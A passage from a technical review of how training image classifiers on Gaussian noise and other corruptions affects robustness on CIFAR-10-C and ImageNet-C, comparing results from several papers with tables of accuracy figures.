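There is good evidence that networks can overfit to a particular noise strength. One network was trained on noise with a sigma of 0.5, which has an average size of about 135 on the scale used in the tests with growing noise. In those tests, it had misclassified half of the pictures by the time the noise reached 74.8, a little over half the strength it had trained on. The network trained on five values of sigma, all below 0.5, did not reach that error rate until the noise reached 130.1.

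The share of clean pictures in training also matters. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* compares adding Gaussian noise to every picture with adding it to half of them. Networks trained with noise on every picture overfitted severely to its strength. Keeping half of the pictures clean reduced the overfitting but did not remove it, since accuracy still had a local peak at a sigma of 0.2. The difference between the two schemes was larger on ImageNet-100-C, which has 100 classes, than on CIFAR-10-C. On CIFAR-10-C, the best sigma was 0.1 with half of the pictures clean and 0.05 with noise on all of them.

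A network can overfit to one noise strength and still transfer to other corruptions. The network trained at sigma 0.5 was much more overfitted than the one trained on five strengths, but it did better on corruptions outside the noise family. The decline in accuracy beyond sigma 0.5 is weak evidence of overfitting, because very strong noise hides the subject and leaves less to learn from each picture.

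This makes overfitting to strength a poor explanation for the 2018 result. Geirhos and colleagues trained on a range of strengths, which should have protected their networks from it. Strong test noise is a more likely cause, since their uniform noise was as disruptive as noise with a sigma of about 0.67 at full contrast. Rusak and colleagues call the 2018 noise levels vastly higher than their own. That is a fair description of salt-and-pepper noise on 95% of the pixels, but a sigma of 0.67 is only a third above Rusak and colleagues' best training value. They did not test the effect of noise strength directly by repeating the 2018 training with weaker noise at full contrast.

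Extremely strong noise can also limit what a network learns. Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*, trained small, fully connected networks on handwritten digits and similar images. They gave each pixel a fixed chance of being replaced by a random shade of grey. Networks trained with 80% of the pixels replaced still labelled at least about 70% of clean images correctly. At around 90%, their accuracy was close to that of a simple rule that averages the training images of each class and picks the class whose average is most like the new image.

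The mathematics behind this result applies to very wide networks. When noise dominates, the training images become almost interchangeable, and the classes differ almost only in their average images. The network's score for a class is then roughly the overlap between the test image and that class's average, plus a random error. The ratio of useful signal to error grows with the number of pixels, the number of training images per class and the square of the fraction of signal that survives. Comparing images with class averages works for centred digits, but it would work badly for photographs, where a dog can appear anywhere in the frame. This may be one reason why very strong noise teaches an image classifier little of general use. The 2018 networks also trained on milder noise, so they did not necessarily rely on class averages.

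### Choosing the strength and the share of corrupted pictures

One natural choice is to train at the noise strength expected in use. Tahmassebpur and colleagues found that, for each level of test noise, their digit networks did best when trained at about the same level.

Weather corruptions do not always follow this pattern. In *From Snow to Rain*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on traffic signs, adding a corrupted copy of each clean picture made by a separate network that had learned what snow and rain look like. On the heaviest snow, some of their methods did 2 to 3 points better when trained at severity 5 than at severity 2. On the heaviest rain, training at severity 2 worked better. The simplest method reached 66.1% accuracy when trained at severity 2 and 59.2% at severity 5, hardly better than the 57.9% of the clean-trained network. Using the copies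 that most confused the classifier raised accuracy to 70.2% at severity 2 and 62.8% at severity 5. A corruption can therefore be too strong to train on usefully, even when the test corruption is equally strong.

Corrupting a small share of the training pictures can provide most of the gain in robustness. In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026) varied this share from 0% to 100% on CIFAR-10, with ten training runs at each setting. They tested Gaussian noise, salt-and-pepper noise and Gaussian blur, each at three strengths. With salt-and-pepper noise on 20% of the pixels, accuracy on noisy pictures rose from about 25% after clean training to about 91% when 10% to 20% of the training pictures were noisy. With the heaviest blur, accuracy on blurred pictures rose from about 20% to over 80%. Corrupting more of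 the training pictures added little in either case, and with heavy blur it substantially reduced accuracy on clean pictures.

None of these three 2026 studies measured transfer between the corruptions it trained on. Tahmassebpur and colleagues and Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues tested their networks on clean images and on the same corruption, and Martínez-Martínez and colleagues treated snow and rain as separate problems. Their findings concern how to train a network efficiently to handle one corruption. The ImageNet-C results at sigma 0.5 suggest that a network might need more noisy images, or stronger noise, to improve on other corruptions.

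### Noise that adapts to the classifier

Rusak and colleagues also tried to improve on Gaussian noise by using the most confusing noise they could find. Their method, *adversarial noise training*, produces the noise with a second small network called the generator. The generator transforms random Gaussian values separately at each pixel, so it can change how often each noise value occurs but cannot create patterns across the picture. The researchers then rescale the noise so that its overall size always equals the average size of Gaussian noise with a sigma of 0.5.

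Training alternates between the two networks. The generator adjusts its noise to increase the classifier's error, and then the classifier adjusts to reduce its error on the new noise. Half of each batch stays clean, 30% has noise from the current generator, and 20% has noise from earlier versions, so that the classifier does not lose accuracy on the earlier noise. A fresh generator also replaces the current one three times per epoch, in case the current one keeps producing only one kind of noise.

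The learned noise was much more damaging than Gaussian noise of the same size. It made the clean-trained network misclassify images at a median size of 15.7, compared with 39.0 for Gaussian noise. Training on Gaussian noise raised the learned-noise median only to 31.8 with sigma at 0.5 and to 24.0 with five values of sigma, while adversarial noise training raised it to 95.4. Transfer between noises is therefore limited even when both are independent from pixel to pixel and all the pictures have full contrast.

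On ImageNet-C, adversarial noise training reached 51.1% accuracy over all corruptions and 47.7% outside the noise family, with clean accuracy at 76.0%. The 47.7% is only 0.6 points higher than the result for plain Gaussian noise at sigma 0.5. The researchers report one accuracy for each method, so this difference could be due to chance. Without the earlier generators' noise, accuracy outside the noise family fell to 46.5%, below that of plain Gaussian noise. Most of the transfer therefore came from adding a suitable amount of noise, and finding the worst possible noise added little.

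Another version let the generator produce patterns spanning three by three pixels. Accuracy on snow rose from 36% to 39%, probably because the learned noise looked a little like snowflakes, but average accuracy outside the noise family was slightly lower, at 47.0%. Combining this version with pictures repainted in the styles of various artworks raised that average to 50.6% but lowered clean accuracy to 74.1%.

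### Noise in one part of the picture

Lopes, Yin and colleagues (2019) introduced Patch Gaussian in *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation*. The method adds Gaussian noise inside one randomly placed square of each picture and leaves the rest clean. Using a very large square amounts to adding noise to the whole picture. Very strong noise in a small square has almost the same effect as cutting a hole in the picture, a common augmentation that improves accuracy on clean pictures.

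They trained ResNet-50 from scratch for 90 epochs, with squares up to 250 pixels wide and sigma up to 1.0. Their main score is the mean corruption error, which here divides the error on each corruption by AlexNet's error and averages the results, so lower is better.

| ResNet-50 training | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE, all corruptions (%) | mCE without noises (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures | 76.4 | 75.3 | 76.3 |
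| Noise over the whole picture | 75.6 | 73.9 | 75.4 |
| Patch Gaussian | 76.0 | 71.4 | 73.6 |

Patch Gaussian reduced the score outside the noise family by 2.7 points, three times as much as noise over the whole picture did. But the comparison favours patches, because sigma for the whole-picture noise went up to only 0.1. To choose the strengths, Lopes and colleagues looked for the most robust network with at least 76% clean accuracy. No network trained on whole-picture noise met that condition, so they reported the one with the best clean accuracy. Fine-tuning with half of the pictures clean avoids most of the loss of clean accuracy, so Rusak and colleagues could use noise five times as strong.

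A fair comparison of the two papers measures each method against its own paper's baseline. Rusak and colleagues list Patch Gaussian alongside their own clean-trained network, which had a worse mCE (77%) than the network Lopes and colleagues started from (75.3%). This makes the benefit of patches look larger than it was. Measured this way, fine-tuning at sigma 0.5 reduced mCE outside the noise family by about 6.5 points, more than twice the reduction from patches.

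Patches have a clearer advantage on CIFAR-10-C, where Lopes and colleagues measured error relative to a clean-trained network of the same design. Adding noise to the whole picture left average error on corruptions other than noise unchanged for one network and raised it by 11% for another. Patch Gaussian reduced it by 14% and 22% in the same two networks and also improved clean accuracy. Keeping part of each picture clean may therefore work much like keeping some pictures entirely clean, by letting the network continue to use fine detail.

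### Training on every corruption but one

Training on a broader mixture of corruptions gives a very different result from the 2018 leave-one-out experiment. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained CIFAR-10 networks on all but one of their corruptions and tested each network on the missing one. The network trained without impulse noise reached 90.2% accuracy on it, while the 2018 networks trained without uniform or salt-and-pepper noise scored 11% and 14% respectively on the missing noise.

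Shot noise and speckle noise remained in the training mixture when impulse noise was left out, and their similarity to impulse noise is an obvious explanation. Other networks in the same paper help to test this. One was trained on Gaussian noise alone, with sigma up to 0.1. Another was trained with AutoAugment, a mixture of ordinary image edits that an automatic search had selected for clean accuracy. Yin and colleagues removed the brightness and contrast edits from it because the benchmark includes them. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five severities.

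| Tested on | Clean-trained | Gaussian noise only | All other corruptions | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise | 54.3 | 83.1 | 90.2 | 85.6 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 93.4 | 78.3 |
| Speckle noise | 70.4 | 91.7 | 93.5 | 81.3 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.5 | 85.0 | 76.2 |
| JPEG compression | 80.1 | 90.8 | 88.1 | 81.4 |

Training on Gaussian noise alone gave 80% of the full mixture's gain on impulse noise and over 90% of its gain on shot and speckle noise. The related noises that remain in the mixture can therefore account for most of its success on a noise that was left out.

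They do not fully explain why the results differ from those of 2018, though. Impulse noise is a coloured version of salt-and-pepper noise, and Gaussian noise behaves much like uniform noise, so transfer from Gaussian to impulse noise is close to the transfer from uniform to salt-and-pepper noise that failed completely in 2018. AutoAugment reached 85.6% on impulse noise without training on any of the benchmark's noises, so training on a similar noise is not necessary at these strengths. The milder noise and full-contrast images of CIFAR-10-C probably explain much of the difference.

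Yin and colleagues also made the test easier by training a separate network for each severity, so each network was tested on the corruption left out of its training at the severity it had trained on. Software problems excluded motion blur and snow, leaving 13 corruptions. Across these, average accuracy rose from 76.4% with clean training to 91.9%, but the benefit depended on how much room there was to improve. Accuracy on fog rose only from 90.0% to 90.6%, and accuracy on brightness fell slightly, from 94.9% to 94.1%. Training on the other corruptions had likewise added little on MNIST-C, where clean-trained accuracy was already high.

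### Wide mixtures of ordinary edits

AutoAugment's results were also more even across the benchmark than noise training's. Yin and colleagues found that AutoAugment averaged 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 77% for clean training and 83% for Gaussian noise alone. AutoAugment improved accuracy on every corruption except pixelation. On the 12 ImageNet-C corruptions that they could apply just before testing, AutoAugment averaged 58.8% and Gaussian-noise training 57.4%, though noise training was still far better on the noise corruptions.

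AugMix, which blends several randomly edited versions of a picture, shows a similar advantage. In the comparison by Rusak and colleagues, it reached 50.4% outside the noise family, 3.3 points more than Gaussian noise at sigma 0.5. Mixtures like these may not exclude every test corruption. For example, one AugMix edit reduces the number of shades in a picture, and the result looks much like JPEG compression.

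Adding noise can still reduce error when the training mix already contains many augmentations. Lopes and colleagues added Patch Gaussian to AutoAugment and reduced mCE on the non-noise corruptions from 69.7% to 68.2%. In *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* (2026), adding Gaussian noise to AugMix reduced error on all 15 corruptions, by about 4 to 5 points on the three noises and 0.5 to 1.6 points on the others. Adding impulse noise instead also reduced error on all 15, but by less.

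Wide training mixtures can fail on corruptions unlike any they contain. When Martínez-Martínez and colleagues tested networks on traffic signs, one trained with AugMix labelled only 29.7% of pictures correctly in the heaviest rain, about half the accuracy of the clean-trained network. They had replaced part of the original AugMix training, which rewards a network for giving consistent answers to different versions of a picture, with their own standard procedure, and this may have contributed to the poor result.

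## Which pairs of corruptions help each other

Laugros and colleagues did the most systematic study of which corruptions help each other, computing their overlapping score for all 105 pairs of the main ImageNet-C corruptions. They found that noises, blurs, pixelation and JPEG compression tend to help one another, while fog, contrast and brightness have less in common with the rest. However, the score is symmetric, so it can't show when training on one corruption helps with another more than the reverse, which is often the case.

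### Building the score

For a network trained on A and tested on B, robustness is its corrupted accuracy as a fraction of its clean accuracy:

R(A, B) = acc(A, B) / acc(A, clean pictures)

The ratio for each direction is the share of the specialist's gain, as before, but with robustness in place of accuracy:

ratio(A, B) = [R(A, B) − R(clean, B)] / [R(B, B) − R(clean, B)]

The overlapping score combines the two directions:

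overlap(A, B) = max{0, ½ × [ratio(A, B) + ratio(B, A)]}

A corruption has a score of 1 with itself. Because the averaging comes before the cut-off at zero, a loss in one direction cancels a gain in the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three networks have these robustness values:

| Trained on | Robustness on A | Robustness on B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| A | 0.9 | 0.7 |
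| B | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Training on A gains 0.1 on B, where the specialist gains 0.3, so the ratio is 0.33. Training on B loses 0.1 on A, where the specialist gains 0.4, so the ratio is −0.25. Training on A therefore gives a third of the possible improvement on B, while training on B hurts performance on A. The two ratios average about 0.04, which makes A and B look unrelated.

Transfer between real pairs can also be lopsided. In the 2018 table by Geirhos and colleagues, training on blur improved accuracy on low contrast by 34% as much as training on low contrast itself did. Training on low contrast improved accuracy on blur by only 8% as much as training on blur did. All gains are measured against the network trained on clean grey pictures. Averaging the two percentages to 21% would hide the difference between the directions.

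### The ImageNet-C matrix

Laugros and colleagues used ImageNet-100, which keeps every tenth ImageNet class. They trained a ResNet-18 and a DenseNet-121 on each of the 15 corruptions for 40 epochs, leaving half of every batch clean. Training these 30 networks took two weeks on one GPU.

The three noises overlapped strongly, so a network trained on any one of them became more robust to the others. Overlap was also significant across the usual families, among noises, blurs, pixelation and JPEG compression, all of which damage fine texture. The three noises, the four blurs and pixelation had the most total overlap. Fog, contrast, brightness, snow, frost, elastic stretching and JPEG compression had less, which is one reason Laugros and colleagues consider the benchmark unbalanced.

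The matrices for the two designs were very similar, and Laugros and colleagues take this as a sign that the score does not depend on the architecture. But two convolutional networks are limited evidence for this, since both build up their answer from small neighbourhoods of pixels. *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* gives some reason to doubt the conclusion. In its experiments, which alternated clean and noisy epochs, convolutional networks benefited more from impulse noise, while vision transformers, which relate distant patches of a picture directly, did better with Gaussian noise.

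Laugros and colleagues also looked for corruptions that don't overlap with any in ImageNet-C and found two. One paints a border 10 to 45 pixels thick in a single shade, and the other covers a randomly placed square of 50 to 120 pixels. They then tested four networks that other researchers had made robust to ImageNet-C, and three did worse than an ordinary ResNet-50 on both corruptions. One of the three, which Rusak and colleagues trained on learned noise with three-by-three patterns, had an error relative to AlexNet's of 71% on the covered square, compared with 63% for the ordinary network. Networks made robust to one set of corruptions can therefore do worse on corruptions that have zero overlap with that set, although these networks differed from the ones used to compute the overlap scores.

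### Transfer in each direction

An earlier study by the same researchers, *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2019), gives the two directions separately. They trained ResNet-18 on five broad ImageNet classes (bird, dog, insect, primate and fish), adding one noise or one blur to the training set. Corruption strengths ranged from where a network trained on clean images began to make more mistakes to where the images became unpleasant to look at.

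The table gives the ratios for the blurs in per cent, worked out from their rounded robustness values.

| Trained on | Tested on defocus | Tested on zoom | Tested on glass | Tested on motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 100 | 78 | 100 | 80 |
| Zoom blur | 76 | 100 | 79 | 76 |
| Glass blur | 95 | 78 | 100 | 84 |
| Motion blur | 78 | 72 | 88 | 100 |

Training on any one blur gave at least 72% of the specialist's gain on every other blur. The two directions of transfer within a pair never differed by more than about 5 points, so averaging them loses little information. Training on defocus blur helped considerably with motion blur, on which the 2016 fine-tuning study had found a small loss.

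Transfer between noises was just as strong. Training on Gaussian, salt-and-pepper or speckle noise gave between 83% and 106% of the specialist's gain on the other two. The figure above 100% comes from a difference of 0.01 in robustness and means little. Salt-and-pepper training transferred almost completely to Gaussian noise here, whereas in 2018 it failed almost completely on uniform noise. But this test was much easier, since even the clean-trained network kept about 80% of its clean accuracy under the noises, compared with chance performance in 2018.

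Training on a different noise sometimes protects a classifier better than training on the noise used in the test. *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random Lp-norm Corruptions* (2023) compares random noises that range from large changes in a few pixels to small changes across the whole picture. For most of this range, the choice of training noise made little difference. But for noise at the end of the range where only the largest change to any pixel is limited, training on other noises gave the best protection. The wider benefit depended on the dataset, as training on a single noise generally improved the average benchmark score on CIFAR pictures but not on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

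The two studies by Laugros and colleagues conflict on transfer between blur and noise. In 2019 they wrote that robustness to blur does not help with Gaussian noise, but their later matrix shows significant overlap between the two. A 2019 experiment supports the earlier statement. Training a network on nine other alterations, including blur, contrast loss, rotation and covered squares, raised its robustness to Gaussian noise only from 0.81 to 0.83. Adding Gaussian noise to the mixture raised it to 0.96.

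The matrix can't show whether the benefit goes both ways, because its scores would also be positive if noise training helped with blur but blur training did nothing for noise. Jang and Tong's networks did improve on noise after strong blur training, so each kind of training may well help with the other corruption when heavy blur is included from the start. The milder corruptions and five easy classes used in 2019 may have left less room for improvement.

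In the 2019 study, the clearest one-way transfer was from adversarial noise to ordinary alterations. Training on four versions of adversarial noise raised robustness to Gaussian noise from 0.81 to between 0.91 and 0.96, and robustness to blur from 0.78 to at least 0.91. Training on all ten ordinary alterations, including Gaussian noise and blur, gave almost no protection against adversarial noise. Adversarial training also lowered robustness to contrast changes, from 0.87 to between 0.73 and 0.78, and to brightness changes, from 0.94 to at most 0.88. Laugros and colleagues call adversarial robustness and robustness to ordinary alterations independent because the average over the ten alterations hardly changed, but the individual results look more like a trade-off.

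### Forty corruptions in six groups

In *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) extended the overlapping score to 40 corruptions, again with ResNet-18 and ImageNet-100. They described each corruption by its list of 40 scores and used a clustering algorithm to group corruptions with similar lists. They increased the number of groups until the average correlation between lists within a group was above 0.5, which took six groups.

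Five of the six groups are easy to recognise: spatial changes (such as shifts and rotations), blurs, lighting changes, fine-grained artefacts and colour distortions. The sixth is a mixed group with much less overlap among its members. The lighting group includes contrast and brightness changes, and the fine-grained artefacts include several noises. Noises and blurs overlap in the first matrix but can still fall into different groups, because two corruptions can help each other somewhat and have different patterns of overlap with the other 38.

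To check the groups, Laugros and colleagues measured the accuracy that 21 existing networks lost under each corruption, using networks that varied widely in design and training. Across the networks, the losses under two corruptions from the same group had an average correlation of 0.67, compared with 0.10 for corruptions from different groups. So a network that loses little accuracy under one lighting change will usually lose little under another, but this barely helps predict its loss under noise. The check is useful because it doesn't rely on single-corruption training, but it can't show the direction of transfer.

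### Thirteen single-corruption networks

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) are much more pessimistic about transfer in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. Their collection of 204 networks includes 13 ResNet-50s that they trained from scratch on full ImageNet for 120 epochs, each on one type of corruption at random severities. They conclude that robustness transfers in some cases, but that overall each network is robust only to the corruption it trained on.

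The table gives accuracy in per cent. The average covers 20 types of corruption. For most of these, Taori and colleagues tested both images corrupted just before testing and the benchmark's saved files, making 38 tests in all.

| Trained on | Clean pictures | Average over corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures | 76.1 | 42.1 |
| Gaussian noise | 73.0 | 45.6 |
| Brightness | 75.3 | 43.9 |
| Spatter | 75.2 | 42.8 |
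| Saturate | 74.9 | 42.4 |
| Frost | 73.8 | 42.4 |
| JPEG compression | 73.6 | 41.8 |
| Contrast | 72.0 | 40.9 |
| Pixelation | 68.5 | 39.6 |
| Motion blur | 67.5 | 38.7 |
| Fog | 71.8 | 37.9 |
| Zoom blur | 61.3 | 33.3 |
| Greyscale | 63.3 | 28.3 |
| Defocus blur | 31.9 | 18.2 |

Eight of the 13 networks had lower average accuracy than the clean-trained one, even though the average includes the corruption each was trained on. The fog-trained network's average fell by 4.2 points, so its losses on the other corruptions must have outweighed any gain on fog. Small improvements in the average may not involve any transfer. Training on saturation changes cut the accuracy lost under those changes from 12 points to 1, which alone would raise the average by about half a point. It rose by only 0.3, so the network probably got slightly worse on the other corruptions overall.

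These results probably differ from those of Laugros and colleagues largely because of the training mix. The low clean accuracies suggest that these networks trained on few or no clean pictures, which also ruined accuracy on sharp photographs in the 2016 blur study. Blur training would probably give far better results if half of each batch were clean, as in the overlapping-score experiments.

Dividing by clean accuracy would also make the defocus network look better than it is. Its robustness is 0.57, slightly above the clean-trained network's 0.55, even though it correctly labelled fewer than half as many corrupted pictures.

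Taori and colleagues also trained a network on four corruptions together: Gaussian noise, contrast, motion blur and JPEG compression. It averaged 51.8%, far above any of the 13 other networks, and scored 72.7% on clean pictures. Those four corruptions make up eight of the 38 tests. If the whole improvement had come from those eight tests, accuracy on each would have had to rise by about 46 points, which would put it above the network's accuracy on clean pictures. The training must therefore have improved accuracy on other corruptions too, most likely the remaining noises and blurs.

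### A vision transformer on noise and blur

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) found that training on Gaussian blur or Gaussian noise made little or no difference to accuracy on the other corruption. They fine-tuned copies of ViT-B/16, a transformer already trained on millions of pictures, for at most ten epochs on 10,000 pictures with one of the two corruptions. Training on the heaviest blur raised accuracy on new blurred pictures from 64.9% to 75.3%.

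Dodge and Karam had found the same result when they fine-tuned VGG-16, so the lack of transfer is not unique to transformers. Gao and colleagues also compared their network's internal features for clean and corrupted versions of the same picture, and found that fine-tuning barely changed their similarity. The network had apparently learned to make better use of features it already had, so it would have little to carry over to a different corruption. With only 1,000 test pictures, though, a gain or loss of a point or two could have gone undetected.

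## What Gaussian-noise training gains and loses

Training on Gaussian noise makes a classifier much better on other types of noise and on some corruptions that don't look like noise, such as glass blur and pixelation, but much worse on fog and low contrast. Two groups measured these effects separately for each corruption on both CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C. The size of the losses depends heavily on the strength of the test corruption and how the test images were stored.

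### Fifteen corruptions on CIFAR-10-C

Yin and colleagues report the most complete results, using CIFAR-10 networks. To train their network on noise, they added Gaussian noise to every training image, with sigma drawn at random between 0 and 0.1. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five severities, and the change in whole percentage points. It includes two of the benchmark's extra corruptions, speckle noise and Gaussian blur, but omits frost and Gaussian noise.

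| Tested on | Clean-trained | Noise-trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise | 54.3 | 83.1 | +29 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | +25 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.5 | +24 |
| Speckle noise | 70.4 | 91.7 | +21 |
| Pixelation | 73.2 | 89.8 | +17 |
| JPEG compression | 80.1 | 90.8 | +11 |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7 | 79.1 | +6 |
| Snow | 85.1 | 88.4 | +3 |
| Zoom blur | 80.5 | 81.6 | +1 |
| Defocus blur | 84.6 | 83.7 | −1 |
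| Elastic stretching | 86.0 | 84.3 | −2 |
| Brightness | 94.9 | 92.4 | −2 |
| Motion blur | 80.8 | 77.2 | −4 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | −18 |
| Contrast reduction | 82.3 | 57.0 | −25 |

Training on Gaussian noise lowered the error on nine corruptions and raised it on six. The error fell by about three-quarters on shot noise, from 32.3% to 7.7%, but almost tripled on fog, from 10.0% to 28.1%.

Most of the small losses probably have little to do with the particular corruption. The noise-trained network was also 2.6 points less accurate on clean pictures (93.7%, down from 96.3%), and its losses on defocus blur, elastic stretching and brightness were no larger than that. Its accuracy fell further only on motion blur, fog and contrast reduction.

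The benchmark's four families don't predict these results well. The digital family contains the largest loss, on contrast, and two substantial gains, on pixelation and JPEG compression. In the weather family, performance improved on snow but got much worse on fog. Yin and colleagues looked for the cause in the spatial frequencies of the corruptions.

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* reports nearly the same experiment, with the same range of sigma and 15 corruptions. The direction of change is the same for 13 of them. The exceptions are zoom blur and Gaussian blur, which got worse in this study by 3 points and 1 point. Motion blur fell by almost 10 points instead of 4. The effect on most blurs therefore seems to vary between pairs of networks, but the large gains and the two large losses appear in both papers.

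The papers differ most on contrast, where average accuracy fell from 92.2% with clean training to 58.9% with noise training in one paper (33 points) and from 82.3% to 57.0% in the other (25 points). The disagreement is mainly about the clean-trained networks. One possible reason is that the paper reporting 92.2% took its clean-trained network from another group's public release, so its training may have differed in more than the noise. The test images do not explain the difference, because both papers list the same accuracies, to within rounding, for an adversarially trained network on all 15 corruptions. It is safest to compare networks only within the same paper.

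### Losses at each severity

The next table gives accuracy in per cent at each severity on CIFAR-10-C, because an average over severities does not show how quickly the losses grow. It comes from the same study as the 92.2% figure and includes a third network, trained with sigma up to 0.4.

| Corruption and severity | Clean-trained | Sigma up to 0.1 | Sigma up to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast 1 | 94.7 | 90.5 | 76.5 |
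| Contrast 2 | 94.2 | 77.1 | 50.7 |
| Contrast 3 | 93.7 | 63.7 | 36.5 |
| Contrast 4 | 92.5 | 43.7 | 26.0 |
| Contrast 5 | 85.7 | 19.4 | 18.0 |
| Fog 1 | 94.9 | 91.5 | 78.9 |
| Fog 2 | 94.8 | 86.1 | 65.5 |
| Fog 3 | 94.0 | 77.9 | 52.0 |
| Fog 4 | 91.7 | 64.1 | 38.6 |
| Fog 5 | 76.6 | 38.0 | 24.0 |

At severity 1, training with Gaussian noise of sigma up to 0.1 lowered accuracy by about 4 points on contrast and 3 on fog, not much more than Yin and colleagues' network lost on clean pictures. At severity 5, it lowered accuracy by 39 points on fog and by 66 on contrast, where the resulting 19.4% is not far above the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes. The clean-trained network lost little accuracy over the first four levels of contrast reduction, but the noise-trained one was already wrong on more than half of the pictures at severity 4.

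Stronger training noise made both losses worse at every severity and brought few gains. The network trained at sigma up to 0.4 was better on impulse noise than the one trained at up to 0.1 (84.5% against 81.5%), but about 7 points worse on shot noise, speckle noise, pixelation, JPEG compression and elastic stretching. Even a network trained at a sigma of 0.15 generalized poorly, correctly labelling 99.9% of its noisy training pictures but only 77.5% of new pictures with the same noise.

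### The same pattern on ImageNet

Both groups repeated the experiment on ImageNet, one with ResNet-50 and the other with InceptionV3. They added noise to every training image, with sigma up to 0.4, and applied the test corruptions in memory just before testing. Software problems limited both groups to the same 12 corruptions. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Tested on | ResNet-50, clean-trained | ResNet-50, noise-trained | InceptionV3, clean-trained | InceptionV3, noise-trained |
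|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 44.9 | 69.6 | 40.3 | 67.5 |
| Shot noise | 42.9 | 68.2 | 38.7 | 67.5 |
| Impulse noise | 42.1 | 67.9 | 38.0 | 66.4 |
| Glass blur | 41.9 | 52.2 | 26.4 | 39.4 |
| Pixelation | 58.3 | 61.7 | 42.8 | 51.8 |
| JPEG compression | 66.3 | 70.0 | 56.2 | 63.6 |
| Elastic stretching | 56.4 | 60.0 | 46.8 | 51.6 |
| Defocus blur | 50.2 | 52.9 | 40.3 | 43.4 |
| Zoom blur | 36.6 | 36.5 | 31.6 | 33.0 |
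| Brightness | 69.8 | 66.9 | 68.6 | 68.8 |
| Contrast reduction | 44.5 | 35.8 | 45.2 | 39.0 |
| Fog | 57.2 | 47.4 | 60.0 | 54.0 |

InceptionV3 got worse on only two corruptions, fog and contrast. ResNet-50 got worse on both of these and also lost 3 points on brightness, while its accuracy on zoom blur did not change. Both networks lost about 2 points on clean pictures and three to five times as much on fog and contrast.

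These losses are smaller in percentage points than those on CIFAR-10-C, but the clean-trained networks were also less accurate to begin with. On fog, ResNet-50 lost 17% of its accuracy, and the CIFAR-10 network of Yin and colleagues lost 20%. On the contrast corruption, they lost 20% and 31% respectively. The comparison is rough because the benchmarks use different severities.

InceptionV3's accuracy on clean ImageNet images fell slowly as the training noise got stronger, from 75.9% without noise to 75.5% at sigma 0.1, 74.2% at 0.4 and 72.4% at 0.8. Accuracy on fog and contrast fell much more, which a check of clean accuracy alone would miss.

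### How saved files hide the losses

The losses on ImageNet nearly disappear when the test uses the JPEG files that Hendrycks and Dietterich released. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* tested the same two InceptionV3 networks both ways. On the JPEG files, noise training lowered accuracy from 52.4% to 52.3% on fog and from 35.9% to 35.8% on contrast. The table gives the change at each severity, in percentage points.

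| Severity | Contrast, in memory | Contrast, saved files | Fog, in memory | Fog, saved files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.7 | +1.4 | −2.1 | +1.6 |
| 2 | −2.8 | +1.7 | −3.4 | +1.2 |
| 3 | −6.3 | +0.4 | −5.8 | +0.1 |
| 4 | −13.4 | −3.1 | −6.8 | −0.7 |
| 5 | −6.9 | −1.3 | −11.4 | −2.5 |

Even on the saved files, the noise-trained network did worse than the clean-trained one at the two highest severities, though small gains at the lower severities cancel this out in the average. On the strongest contrast reduction in memory, the clean-trained network scored 9.7% and the noise-trained one 2.8%. The loss looks modest in points only because the clean-trained network's score was already so low.

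The gap narrows mainly because the clean-trained network does worse on the saved files. Its accuracy on fog was 7.6 points lower on those files than on images corrupted in memory, while the noise-trained network's was only 1.7 points lower. For the contrast corruption, the drops were 9.3 and 3.2 points, respectively. The noise-trained network probably lost less because its training had made it more tolerant of JPEG damage, as its 7-point gain on the JPEG corruption suggests. That tolerance partly offsets the harm noise training does on fog.

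On noisy pictures, using the compressed saved files lowered the noise-trained network's accuracy more. On the strongest Gaussian noise, its accuracy was 57% with uncompressed pictures in memory and 10% with the saved files. In one example, it recognised a space shuttle with 99% confidence in the uncompressed picture but called the compressed version a submarine, although a person can hardly tell the two apart. Results on the saved files therefore understate both this network's gains on noise and its losses on fog and contrast.

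Both versions of the test are valid. The saved files are arguably closer to ordinary use, since most photographs of real fog are also stored as JPEGs. But they combine fog with compression, so only the in-memory test isolates how noise training affects accuracy on fog.

Lopes and colleagues also tested the same networks on images corrupted in memory and on the saved, compressed files, using weaker training noise (sigma up to 0.1). In memory, noise training raised ResNet-50's error by 7% on fog and 5% on contrast, relative to the clean-trained network's error. Compression can shrink this increase, which was only about 1% on the saved files. But the deeper ResNet-200's error on those files still rose by about 6% on both corruptions.

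### Whether clean pictures in the mix prevent the losses

All of these networks trained with noise on every picture. Rusak and colleagues, who kept half of each batch clean, found much smaller changes. With sigma at 0.5, their ResNet-50 went from 46% to 44% on fog and stayed at 39% on contrast. The clean pictures may have prevented larger drops.

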